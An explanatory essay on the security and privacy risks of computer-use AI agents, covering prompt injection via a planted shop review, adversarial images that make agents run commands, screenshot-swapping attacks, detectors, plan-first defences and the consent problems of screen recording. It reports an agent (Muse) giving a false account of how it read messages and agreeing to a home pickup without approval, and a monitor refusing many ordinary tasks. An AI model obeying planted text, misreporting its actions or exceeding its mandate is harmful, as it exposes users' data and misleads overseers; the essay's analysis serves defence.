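A computer-use agent that checks the user's bank balance and then looks up bicycle prices has both in its context window. The same-origin policy keeps the bank's page and the shop's page from reading each other, but it doesn't stop the agent from reading a number in one window and typing it into the other, because the browser treats the agent's typing as the user's. The separation between desktop programs doesn't help either, since an agent allowed to use both the spreadsheet and the browser can copy the household budget into a web form without exploiting a flaw in either program.

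In prompt injection, an attacker puts text or images where a model will read them, hoping it will follow them as if they came from the user. Suppose a user lets an agent use the spreadsheet program and the browser, and asks it whether they can afford a bicycle. The agent reads the budget, switches to the bank's tab and sees a balance of 1,900. It then opens a shop's website, where an attacker has posted a review with instructions for AI assistants to enter the customer's available funds in a linked form. If the agent complies, the attacker gets the balance.

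The 2014 screen-sharing attacks also carried information from one site to another, but the attacker had to make the private page appear and then pick the information out of the video. An agent that follows hostile instructions can find the information itself, such as an account balance, and send it to the attacker.

The attacker may not need a website. If the client captures the whole screen, anyone who can send the user a message can get a line of text to the model. The notification on the example desk came from the user's sister, but a stranger's would appear in the same corner. A client that reads the accessibility tree may also pass the model text that the user can't see.

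Developers train models to prioritize the user's request over text on a page, but this training can fail because the request, the earlier steps and the screenshots all reach the model in the same context window.

### The confused deputy

Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone manipulates into using its authority on their behalf. Norm Hardy, a computer scientist, described the problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder that held both its own statistics and the company's billing records. A user who wasn't allowed to change the billing file entered its name as the destination for the compiler's output. The compiler then overwrote the file, because the operating system checked the compiler's permissions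 rather than the user's.

On the example desk, the agent is the deputy. It has the user's logins and approved apps, which the author of the review lacks. The operating system can check whether the agent's client may click, and the bank can check the login cookie, but neither can check whether the click came from the user's question or the review. One remedy for the compiler is to make each request carry its own authority, so that the compiler can write only where the person asking could. This is much harder with an agent, because nothing about a click shows which of the two led to it.

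*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the term "confused deputy" to agents that click on the wrong thing because they are mistaken about what is on the screen. The model may misjudge a position, the screen may change between the capture and the click, or an attacker may alter the screenshot before the model receives it. To demonstrate such an attack, the researchers built a mock dashboard for a company's security staff and a tool called ScreenSwap, which swaps the pictures of two buttons in the screenshot. A model aiming for "Acknowledge Alert" would then click "Admin: Reset Credentials."

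ScreenSwap assumes that the attacker already controls the agent's client. This is a strong assumption, since such an attacker could send the click without involving the model. The swap mainly disguises the attack, because the model's record would show a harmless intention and anyone investigating would probably attribute the reset to an ordinary misclick.

### Harmless requests with harmful results

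*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do when the user asks for nothing wrong. Its 300 handwritten tasks cover eight applications on a virtual Ubuntu computer. In 159 tasks, the danger is in the agent's surroundings, such as a fake login page or a misleading pop-up. In the other 141, the agent causes harm by carrying out the request, for example by forwarding a document that contains passwords to someone outside the company. Only some of the tasks involve prompt injection in the strict sense.

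Each agent attempted each task three times, and the researchers counted a task as unsafe if the agent did the harmful thing in any of the three runs. A rate for single attempts would therefore be lower. All six open models, whose weights anyone can download, were unsafe on more than 90% of the tasks. The two Claude models did better:

| Type of task | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
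|---|---|---|---|
| Fake login pages | 64 | 75.0% | 57.8% |
| Pop-ups | 50 | 94.0% | 44.0% |
| Sending private data out | 25 | 92.0% | 44.0% |
| Harmful code in a project | 13 | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| All 300 tasks | 300 | 73.0% | 48.0% |

The pop-up figures show how often the agent clicked the option that trusted the pop-up, and a click alone doesn't mean that anything was stolen. The researchers also had a model write each pop-up to fit the task, so the attacks were more closely tailored than most real ones would be.

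Opus sometimes recognized that a pop-up was not a real Chrome dialog and dismissed it, while Sonnet took such pop-ups for real ones. In the code projects, both models followed the written instructions and ran the setup scripts without reading them.

When the Claude models refused a task, they almost always did so at the first step. They rarely reconsidered once they had started. This is worrying in the bicycle example because the agent would come across the hostile review partway through a task that began innocently.

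Dividing the work among several models made harmful actions more common. In some systems, one model splits a task into small steps and another operates the screen. Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet had refused on its own but carried out in such a system. Sonnet carried out 27.9% of these harmful tasks when they gave it the original request again, compared with 79.1% when they gave it the list of steps instead. A step such as typing a name into a field looks harmless by itself.

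The researchers also ran the Claude models on two older sets of tests. On 216 computer-use tasks from VPI-Bench, in which the hostile instructions are visible on the screen, attacks succeeded 65.3% of the time against Sonnet and 44.3% against Opus. On OS-Harm, which mixes injection with deliberate misuse and ordinary mistakes, the rates were 9.0% for Sonnet and 9.3% for Opus. An injection rate therefore means little without a description of the attack. Both models date from late 2025, and Anthropic has released several since.

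### Images that work as commands

Hostile instructions don't have to be readable. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) made small changes to an ordinary-looking picture until a model that saw it on a web page tended to write a command the attacker had chosen. They tested every combination of 15 harmful goals, two web pages, four harmless tasks and five open models, for a total of 600 cases.

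The study measured success at three stages. In 507 of 600 cases (84.5%), the model produced the attacker's command as text. In 282 (47.0%), the agent's software recognized it as an action to carry out. In 122 (20.3%), the command caused the harm, such as copying a private key, deleting a folder or stopping a service. In one successful case, the agent ran the command and then returned to the user's task, so the user might have noticed only the finished task.

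The attack caused harm in 55.8% of cases with Qwen3.5-4B but never with UI-TARS-1.5-7B. UI-TARS produced the attacker's text every time, but the attack failed because the model misclicked and repeated itself, not because it recognized the danger.

Several conditions favored the attacker. The researchers optimized each picture on the same model they then attacked, which an outsider can't do directly with a closed model such as Claude or ChatGPT. The picture also had to be in exactly the right place. In one check, it worked in 11 of 12 cases at its original position and in none of 96 when they moved it. All the harmless tasks already required the agent to open a terminal. Claude Code and ChatGPT's computer-use plugin, which don't let the model type in terminals, would have blocked this route.

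In *MIRAGE: Stealthy Visual Prompt Injection* (unrelated to the earlier *Mirage* study of missing images), Dai, Ma and colleagues consider an attacker who controls only an ad slot or a product picture on an otherwise trustworthy site. This is probably the most realistic placement, because anyone can buy an advertisement. But they too assume that the attacker has full access to the agent's model while preparing the image.

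The experiments therefore give the attacker quite different advantages:

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups (Ding and colleagues) | A window on top of the page | Knowledge of the user's task, to word the pop-up |
| Altered picture (Liu, Sun and colleagues) | One image at a fixed place on a page | A copy of the agent's model |
| Advertisement (Dai and colleagues) | An ad slot or product picture on a trusted site | A copy of the agent's model |
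| ScreenSwap (Liu, He and colleagues) | The agent's own client | Nothing from the model |

### One percent, 200 times

Suppose a better model follows hostile instructions only 1% of the time. If the chance of success on each exposure is *p* and the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* exposures is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each exposure to a hostile instruction independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The chance passes 50% at 69 exposures. Reducing the rate to 0.1% lowers the figure for 200 exposures to about 18%, which is still not negligible for someone whose agent browses the web every day.

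The exposures are probably not independent, though. A model that ignores a particular review once will probably ignore it again. In the extreme case where 1% of attacks always work and the rest never do, showing the same attack 200 times still gives it only a 1% chance of success.

The results from Ding and colleagues suggest that some situations reliably lead Opus to act unsafely, while others rarely do. Opus was unsafe in at least one of its three runs on 144 tasks, and in all three runs on 89 of those. If every run had carried the same independent risk, about 20%, Opus would have been unsafe in all three runs on only about two tasks.

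This doesn't necessarily help the user. An attacker can try 200 different texts instead of repeating one, which brings the chance of success back toward 87%, and can learn from each failure. The attacker can also reuse a reliable attack against everyone with the same model. If a million people's agents each met one attack with a 1% chance of success, the expected number of victims would be 10,000 whether or not the outcomes were independent. If they were independent, the actual number would be close to 10,000 every time. If they depended entirely on the attack, one attack in a hundred would succeed against all million people and the rest would fail completely.

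### Detectors and safety prompts

*SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that examines each screenshot before the agent acts on it and doesn't need a large model. It measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the image, because hostile images tend to be unusually smooth. It also extracts the text, including faint text that a person might miss, and looks for requests for passwords, invitations to click and attempts to override the user's instructions.

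Across eight kinds of attack, SnapGuard caught an average of 66% and took 1.81 seconds per image. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same job, it caught 55% and took 14.5 seconds per image. But GPT-4o raised no false alarms, while SnapGuard flagged 14% of harmless screenshots. For one kind of attack that alters screenshots, SnapGuard caught only 13%, about the same as its false-alarm rate.

The false alarms may be a bigger problem than the missed attacks. Checking every screenshot with SnapGuard in a 30-action task would add almost a minute and raise about four false alarms. Real attacks are presumably rare. If one screenshot in 1,000 contained an attack, SnapGuard would raise about 14,000 false alarms for every 66 attacks it caught, so only about one alarm in 200 would be real, and most people would turn it off. Du and colleagues tested SnapGuard against random noise, but an attacker who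 knew how it worked could adjust an image to get past it.

Software by Liu, He and colleagues checks the click instead of the whole screenshot. It compares the image around the click and the model's stated reason for clicking with examples of safe and dangerous actions, and blocks the click if either looks dangerous. This takes about 14 milliseconds on a data-center processor. The stated reason matters because a "Send" button looks the same whatever is in the message. In 20 test scenarios with such buttons, checking the image caught none of the dangerous clicks, while checking the stated reason caught all of them.

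On 260 screenshots from professional programs, the combined check stopped 87.4% of wrong clicks but also blocked 11.2% of correct ones, or about three in a task with 30 clicks. It doesn't detect harm in typed text, so it wouldn't stop an agent from typing the bank balance into a form. Because it evaluates each click separately, it would also miss a harmful series of clicks that look harmless individually. If an attacker controls the client, as in ScreenSwap, the client could presumably also supply a false reason.

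The simplest measure is to add a safety instruction to the system prompt. Ding and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks chosen from those where Opus had failed every time. The instruction reduced Opus's failure rate from 100% to 50%, but Sonnet's only from 98% to 84%. A monitoring system called MirrorGuard, which corrects an agent's reasoning when it detects a risk, reduced one open model's failure rate on the same tasks from 100% to 24%. But it also refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks, so the agent was safer partly because it did less.

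### Planning before looking

A more radical defense keeps the model that makes decisions from seeing the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL, a system for text-based tools, to computer use. One model, the planner, receives only the user's request and writes the whole plan in advance as a program with many branches. A second model looks at the screen and answers the plan's questions, such as where the search box is or whether a login page is showing. Its answers determine which of the existing branches the program follows, but they can't add new ones.

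For the bicycle question, the plan might read the budget, the bank balance and a price, and then do a subtraction. A request for the balance in a review would have no effect, because no step in the plan types the balance anywhere. The arrangement could also help with privacy, because if the second model ran on the user's own computer, the planner's provider would never receive a screenshot.

The planner can't see the screen, so it has to plan for everything that might appear there. The plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, many of which the agent didn't use in a given run. The system needed 1.88 times as many tokens as an ordinary agent. Tokens are the pieces of text that models process and providers charge for.

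The loss of ability was larger. Foerster and colleagues report that the system retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but that figure allows five attempts at each task. The comparison covered 109 tasks and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the ordinary agent's model. The protected system completed 28% of them on the first attempt and 57% at least once in five. Someone who has to try five times and check each result may prefer to do the work by hand. Better planners should narrow the gap, since the choice of planner mattered more than that of the screen-reading model.

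The plan also can't protect the agent from false answers, an attack Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Plans usually include a step for closing cookie notices, so an advertisement that looked like one could get the agent to click through to the attacker's site. The researchers added two checks. One compared the screenshot with the page's underlying code, and the other consulted a second model. They found attacks that got past both, and the second check raised the token cost to 6.57 times that of an ordinary agent.

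Even so, the attacker can do far less than against an ordinary agent. They can influence only actions already in the plan, and to misdirect something like a bank transfer they would have to deceive the screen-reading model several times in the right order. A simpler attack would be to supply a false number. If the plan copies the bicycle's price from the shop's page into the budget, whoever controls the page can choose the price that gets entered.

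### Asking the user and allowing less

According to TechRadar's *AI can be dangerous without being evil*, OpenAI requires ChatGPT to get the user's approval for major actions and also uses automated monitoring. An approval prompt before the agent submitted the form would give the user a chance to question the bicycle shop's request for their bank balance.

Confirmation prompts take the user's time and attention. If an agent showed one before each of 30 actions and the user took five seconds to answer each, answering them would take two and a half minutes, about as long as checking a budget by hand. Showing prompts only before risky actions is quicker, but then something has to classify actions as risky or safe. If the model does this, hostile text can influence the classification too.

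Models can also misjudge the risk when no attacker is involved. In tests by Ding and colleagues, Opus read abusive messages in full and then forwarded them, apparently because it treated sending as neutral. TechRadar reports that OpenAI acknowledged 53 cases during research and evaluation in which agents uploaded users' images to outside hosting sites as unlisted links. The agents may have treated the upload as a routine step, in which case they would treat a screenshot of the example desk the same way.

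Removing permissions doesn't rely on anyone's judgment in the moment. An attacker can steal the bank balance through the review only if the agent reads the review, has access to the balance and can send it somewhere. An agent limited to the spreadsheet program can still answer most of the bicycle question without ever reading a stranger's review, but it also can't look up prices.

Some programs meet all of those conditions by themselves, which limits what this approach can achieve. An email program contains private messages, displays text from anyone who has the user's address and can send mail to anyone. Approving only that app still gives an attacker everything needed to steal an old bank statement.

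### Flaws in the apps

OpenAI offers an optional setting called Lockdown Mode for people who handle very sensitive information. It restricts connections to outside services and limits or turns off features such as live browsing, file downloads and the agent. It is meant to keep the model from sending anything out, even if it follows hostile instructions.

ChatGPT can show a preview of a web page it has written. OpenAI put that preview in a sandbox so that its code couldn't reach the rest of ChatGPT or contact outside sites without approval. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* describes how researchers at the security company Check Point got around the sandbox, which allowed pop-up windows that were free of its restrictions. A hostile prompt or shared chat could have used a pop-up to send out data from the user's conversations or to display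 a convincing fake login page. The mistake was in the ordinary web code around the model, so the model's training made no difference. OpenAI has since fixed the flaw on its servers.

ChatGPT's Mac app had a simpler flaw in 2024. The engineer Pedro José Pereira Vieito found that it stored conversations on the computer as plain text, according to Fortune (2024). Another program that could open the files could read them without any prompt injection. OpenAI then released a version that encrypts the conversations. Even if a bank protects an account balance from other software, a user who discusses the balance with a chatbot also relies on the chatbot's app to store the conversation safely.

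In May 2026, attackers compromised a widely used open-source library, and the malicious code reached two OpenAI employees' devices. The attackers took a limited number of credentials from the company's code repositories, and OpenAI told Mac users to update the ChatGPT app, as Engadget's *The ChatGPT desktop app for Mac just got hit* reports. OpenAI found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data. A similar attack that altered the app itself would be far more serious, because it would give the attacker the control over the client that ScreenSwap assumes, along with every screen-recording and accessibility permission users had already granted the app.

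## Whether the user's permission settles the matter

Even if nobody attacks an agent, someone has to decide whether it should have so much access. The usual answer is that the user decided this by installing the agent and approving its permissions. That answer is a good one if the user knew what they were allowing, the access matched what they wanted done, they can withdraw permission later, and the information was theirs to give. Apple bases its privacy rules for Mac apps on much the same idea, that users should have "full transparency, consent, and control" over what apps do with their data.

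Suppose the user of the example desk gives a chatbot's Mac app Full Disk Access and then asks whether they can afford a bicycle. They have agreed to some of what the app can now do, but perhaps not all of it.

### What the user understood

When Apple announced in October 2026 that it would tighten Full Disk Access, it said some developers were using the permission to expose people's files, mail, messages and browsing history "without users' full knowledge and understanding." Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* reports that the desktop apps for agents such as OpenClaw, OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse often encourage users to grant this access. Apple's warning didn't mention Meta or Muse.

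The name "Full Disk Access" may be part of the problem, because it suggests documents. A user could easily approve the permission without remembering that the Mac also stores years of text messages on its disk.

Research on phones supports Apple's general point. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed another 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the people surveyed correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed.

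At the time, Android listed every permission before installation, when the user had no idea how the app would use them. Phones and Macs now usually ask when an app first needs something, so people probably understand current prompts better than those figures suggest. But users turn on Full Disk Access themselves in System Settings, often following the app's setup instructions, and it then covers every later task.

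Experience with computers doesn't always help a user understand a permission prompt. TidBITS has covered Apple for 36 years, but in *Apple Reduces Excessive Sequoia Permission Requests, Shifts to Monthly* its writer admits to not understanding the macOS prompt about bypassing the "system private window picker." A reader explained in the comments that Safari uses Apple's picker and receives only the window the user chooses, while Chrome draws its own picker and so needs access to all the windows first.

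### The Muse dispute

In September 2026, Jason Aten, a technology columnist for Inc., was trying Muse on an iPhone and on a Mac mini he keeps for testing agents. He had been texting a podcast cohost about the new iPhone 18 Pro and his decision to stay with the previous model. Muse then suggested that he write an article about this, although Aten says he had never let it read his messages.

Aten asked Muse how it knew. According to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, Muse replied that its Mac app could read incoming notifications and had passed the information to the iPhone app, but that it had no access to his chat history. Aten then found that Muse was syncing the Mac's Messages database and had reached row 187,462, though he says Full Disk Access was off.

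Meta rejected both explanations. NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions* quotes two Meta executives. Andy Stone said Muse can't read messages unless the user turns on both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector. David Singleton said that even a bug in the app couldn't get past these protections, and that Muse's account of notifications was wrong. Engadget summarizes Meta's position as being that if Aten's messages synced, he must have opted in. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether he gave permission, not whether Muse got the messages.

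In *Muse privacy and trust* (2026), the developer Manton Reece describes testing Meta's claim. He added code to his own Mac app, which like Muse runs without a sandbox, and tried to open the Messages database. macOS blocked the attempt because the app didn't have Full Disk Access. He then tried to have the app control Terminal, in case Terminal had the permission, but macOS displayed another prompt, which he thinks Aten would have noticed.

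This makes Meta's account more likely but doesn't prove it. Reece tested the obvious routes on one Mac, and an unknown flaw in macOS could provide another. The list in System Settings can also be wrong, as The Eclectic Light Company showed with its demonstration app, so Aten may have seen the switch off while Muse still had access. Singleton's point about bugs applies only to Full Disk Access, which macOS enforces. The Messages connector is a setting in Meta's own software, and a bug there could matter if Full Disk Access was already on.

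Neither version is reassuring about consent. If Aten is right, Muse read his messages without permission. If Meta is right, someone who tests agents for a living turned on two settings and later believed he hadn't. Muse was the only source Aten could ask on the spot, and it made things worse by giving him an explanation that Meta and Reece both consider false.

The Mac mini was also supposed to limit the damage. Engadget reports that so many people now buy separate machines for their agents that they have contributed to a shortage of Mac minis. A separate machine doesn't help if they sign in to their messages on it.

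### More access than the task needs

A chatbot might need the bank balance to answer the bicycle question. The balance covers perhaps 900 pixels, while a capture of a 1920 by 1080 monitor contains about 2,300 times as many. The screen-recording permission also covers everything the monitor shows later, even after the user has moved on to something else.

Many developers say they would request less access if they could. *macOS 27.3*, the ifun.de article on their complaints, gives the example of a program that searches for files by name. It may need only a list of file locations, but has to request access to the files' contents too. Some keyboard shortcuts require permission to monitor what the user types. The developers propose permissions that expire automatically and a way to permanently block access to certain folders.

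TidBITS lists a dozen programs that request screen recording for reasons other than making a recording, including Photoshop, Slack, Zoom and Keyboard Maestro, a tool for automating tasks. Some of them can use narrower access, because Apple's picker can give a program a single window. But a person has to choose the window each time. That is a problem for one developer in the TidBITS comments, whose app captures a particular window automatically, and for an agent that works while the user is away. Another developer in the comments says the picker is too basic for a good screenshot tool.

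The design of macOS can also lead people to grant more access than they intended. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) describes a command-line tool that indexes files. The tool has no window, so any request for consent has to come from the app that started it. Many people who run such tools give Terminal Full Disk Access, and any agent they later run in Terminal inherits that access.

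The developers' complaint is fair, but it doesn't excuse all of them. A company with broad access can add features without asking again, so it has little reason to want narrower permissions. The Private Folders feature in the macOS 27.3 beta will test this, because some agent developers may still ask for access to the whole disk.

Even a narrow permission doesn't determine what the agent will do with the information. Shivam points out that Apple cites backup software as a reason for Full Disk Access. macOS uses the same permission for agents, but a backup program copies the household budget without interpreting it, while an agent can read the budget and act on it, for example by writing to the landlord about the rent.

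NDTV Profit also reports a case where the user clearly wanted the agent to act. The YouTuber Matt Robb says he had Muse handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace, and that it gave out his address and agreed to a pickup he hadn't approved. The buyer arrived while he was away. Meta was reportedly looking into it. Robb had presumably agreed to let Muse deal with buyers, which isn't the same as agreeing to let one come to his home.

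### One picture, one session or months of activity

How long an assistant collects information matters as much as how much of the screen it can see. With an Appshot, the user chooses one window at one moment and can look at it before capturing it. During a screen share or a computer-use task, the user can't predict everything that will appear but usually knows that the session is running. A tool that records all day keeps collecting what appears on the screen, even weeks after the user has forgotten it is on.

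ChatGPT's Computer History, which OpenAI released for Macs in August 2026, is a tool of this last kind. It replaced an earlier test feature that worked from screenshots. OpenAI's *Chronicle* describes how that feature saved screenshots on the Mac, sent selected ones to OpenAI's servers to produce written memories, and, while it was running, deleted screenshots more than six hours old.

Computer History doesn't save screenshots. It uses the Mac's accessibility functions to collect text from the screen and events such as clicks, typing and switches between apps. It then works in two stages:

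1. The app saves the raw events in its own protected storage on the Mac and deletes them within 48 hours.
2. OpenAI's servers process the events into short summaries, which the app saves on the Mac as ordinary text files. These stay until the user deletes them.

OpenAI says its servers don't keep the raw events afterward, according to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity* (2026). But Kaspersky's *Dear diary* explains that when ChatGPT uses a summary in a conversation, that text is stored under the same rules as the rest of the chat, so deleting the file on the Mac may not delete every copy.

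Kaspersky cites a test by forensic researchers in which two hours of normal use produced about 3,500 events, roughly one every two seconds. The feature doesn't collect audio, private browsing or the contents of masked password fields. On the example desk, it could collect the bank balance as text if the user opened the bank's tab and hadn't excluded that site.

The summaries may be a greater risk than the raw events because they aren't encrypted, and other programs in the same user account may be able to read them. Mark Beare of the security company Malwarebytes told Help Net Security that the summaries could give data-stealing malware a ready-made map of someone's workday. Kaspersky makes a similar point, though in an article that recommends its own security software for Macs.

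Microsoft's Recall, a feature of some Windows 11 PCs, saves pictures of the screen. Microsoft's *Manage Recall* describes a snapshot every five seconds as long as the screen keeps changing, or up to 5,760 in an eight-hour day. Windows finds the text in them on the PC itself. Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* says the snapshots don't go to Microsoft or anyone else, but Microsoft's *Manage your Recall snapshots and disk space* notes that users who send feedback can attach screenshots to it.

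Windows Central's *How to get started with Windows Recall on Windows 11* lists the choices for how long to keep snapshots: 30, 60, 90 or 180 days, or no limit. Together with what OpenAI and Microsoft say about shorter kinds of access, that gives roughly this picture:

| | What it keeps | Where | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appshot | One window's picture and text | The user's ChatGPT account | Until the user deletes it |
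| Copilot Vision session | Data from the session | Microsoft | Up to 47 hours |
| Computer History, events | Clicks, typing and text from the screen | The Mac | Up to 48 hours |
| Computer History, summaries | Descriptions of what the user did | The Mac, and chats that use them | Until the user deletes them |
| Recall | Pictures of the screen | The PC | 30 to 180 days, or no limit |

Recall keeps far more detail than Computer History, but doesn't send it to a model on someone else's servers. Which is worse depends on whom the user is worried about. For someone who shares a computer with a controlling partner, months of local snapshots could be more dangerous than a copy held by OpenAI.

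Both features are optional, and users can pause them, exclude apps and delete the data collected. ChatGPT lets users clear the last ten minutes, hour or day of Computer History, or all of it. These controls are much better than having none, but they only help people who remember to use them.

Withdrawing a permission or ending a screen share doesn't erase what the app already has. According to OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app*, a user deleting a chat may see a checkbox for deleting its files, including screenshots, but files saved separately in the user's library stay there unless the user deletes them too. Opting out of model training applies to new chats.

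This kind of recording may soon become more common. Tech Brew's *The AI privacy problem we're opting into* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested a "descendant of ChatGPT" could be watching people's computers all the time within six months. If so, users who turn it on will be giving it permission to watch many things they haven't seen yet themselves.

### Asking again

One remedy is to ask the user more than once. Apple tried this in macOS Sequoia with monthly reminders about screen recording. Test versions reminded users more often, until people complained.

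The case for reminders is that someone might grant screen recording for a single meeting and forget about it, or grant it because a tech-support scammer talked them into it. TidBITS mentions a domestic abuser with administrator access who installs a recording program on someone else's Mac. The abuser would find it hard to hide a later prompt that appeared at an unpredictable time.

A TidBITS writer still considers monthly reminders a mistake, arguing that nobody who approved an app the first time will refuse it later because of a confusing sentence, and that people will learn to ignore such prompts. Some malware recorded Mac screens before macOS required permission for it. In 2021, malware called XCSSET got around the requirement by inserting itself into apps that already had permission, so a reminder would have named an app the user trusted.

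In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) showed people permission warnings as they installed phone apps over three weeks. Participants heeded the warnings much less often as time went on, though the decline was slower among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

But people heed some warnings. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analyzed more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Users clicked past about a quarter of Chrome's warnings about malware and phishing and about a tenth of Firefox's. They clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections, which often appeared on harmless sites.

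A monthly reminder about a screenshot tool is more like the warnings about insecure connections. Someone with five such programs would see 60 reminders a year, and in most years none of them would reveal a problem. If one did, the user would probably click "Allow" out of habit. heise online's *More warning dialogs ahead* compares the growing number of Mac prompts to those in Windows Vista, which became notorious for them.

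TidBITS proposes a single follow-up several days after the user grants the permission, when they still remember why they installed the app. That seems better than a monthly prompt. It would do less to prevent abuse of that access a year later, so an occasional notice showing what an app has recently captured might also help.

Companies can also point out that users dislike being asked. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) reported in September that more than 70% of people using ChatGPT's health feature had chosen to let it use their connected health data without asking each time. OpenAI then changed the default for new connections, so ChatGPT asks only before sensitive actions unless the user chooses otherwise.

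Some of those people surely made a considered choice, and others were probably tired of the question, but the number doesn't show how many are in each group. Changing the default also affects the remaining people, up to 30%, because a new user who would have preferred to be asked now has to find the setting.

### People who never agreed

The notification on the example desk contains words the user's sister wrote. She didn't approve any permission or install the chatbot, and she probably doesn't know it exists. Apple warned in October that Full Disk Access can also compromise the privacy of the people users communicate with.

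Encryption doesn't help her here. Apps such as Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message on the sender's device so that only the recipient's device can unscramble it. But the recipient's device has to show the text, and a program with access to that device's screen or accessibility tree can read it.

CircleID's *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy*, by the networking professor Nabil Benamar, emphasizes that the sender has no way to find out. Even the strictest privacy settings in the sister's own app would not affect an assistant on the user's Mac. Disappearing messages may not help either, since Kaspersky notes that Computer History can keep a summary of a conversation after the messaging app has deleted the messages.

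The risk grows with the size of the group. If each of eight other people in a group chat independently has a 10% chance of running an assistant that reads messages, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. The real figure depends on how many people use these tools, and the chances may not be independent, since friends may well use the same ones.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, warned in October 2026 of "the elimination of the possibility to provide privacy as an independent application developer." She wants operating systems to let apps offer their users a choice about whether AI can access their data. Her warning is slightly overstated for now, because an app can still keep its window out of many captures, as Signal did on Windows in 2025 to block Recall. But she has good reason for concern, because the operating system's maker provides that option and could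 remove it.

OpenAI evidently doesn't think the user's permission is always enough. It tells users to pause Computer History during sensitive communications "unless the people involved have agreed." It also told users of the earlier screenshot feature not to record meetings or communications with other people without their consent.

The advice is sensible for a scheduled meeting but nearly useless for a text message, because the user can't ask their sister about a message before it arrives, and by the time they have read it, Computer History may have recorded it. Excluding all messaging apps in advance, as Kaspersky recommends, is more realistic. The user can check whether the exclusion also covers notifications by sending themselves a test message and looking for it in the history.

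The tools' approval prompts mostly protect the user. ChatGPT's plugin for Apple Messages, introduced in August, can search the user's conversations and send replies. By default, the user must approve each message and its recipients before it is sent. This helps the user avoid sending an embarrassing text, but the people whose messages ChatGPT searches get no such prompt.

At work, the other people include clients, patients and colleagues. Ed Gaile of the software company Appfire suggested to Help Net Security that anyone who would have to defend a record of client memos or personnel notes should leave Computer History off on a work computer. Kaspersky gives similar advice to doctors and lawyers, who may have promised confidentiality and can't release themselves from that promise by giving the software permission.

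As a defender of these tools might point out, the sister never had a guarantee of privacy. Her message could always have ended up in a screenshot or been read over the user's shoulder, and for a single message the difference may be small. But a person who shows a friend one message has chosen that message, while an assistant with Full Disk Access can search everything the sister has written for years without anyone deciding that any particular part is worth passing on.

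### Whose computer it is

Adults can let an accountant see their bank statements or give a cleaner their house keys, usually without understanding everything that could go wrong. If consent required full understanding, hardly any agreement with a software company would count. A user who knows roughly what an assistant can read, who receives the data and how long they keep it knows enough to decide whether to let it see their own bank balance, even if someone else would decide differently.

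People with disabilities have a particularly good reason to object to tighter limits. A screen reader speaks the contents of windows aloud for someone who can't see them. It needs to read nearly every program because its user can't say in advance which window will matter. If its permission expired every month, a blind user might be unable to read the renewal prompt. Extra confirmation steps are also harder for someone who controls the computer by voice or with a single switch.

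Measures against recording can also interfere with assistive technology. When Signal blocked screen captures of its Windows app, it warned that the block could affect screen readers and magnifiers, and it let users turn the block off. Computer-use agents could become assistive technology, since a person who can't use a mouse may benefit greatly from a program that can click on anything they name.

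These are good reasons to keep broad permissions available, and for the user's own information they are probably decisive. They are weaker reasons to let a program store what it reads or send it elsewhere. A screen reader, for example, can normally discard text after speaking it. An operating system could therefore let a program read the whole screen but require separate consent before the program stores or uploads what it reads.

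Users have the right to decide about their own computers, but they can't consent for a sister whose message is on the screen. An assistant that summarizes her message and sends the summary to a company's server shares it with someone she didn't choose, whereas a screen reader speaks it aloud to the person she sent it to.
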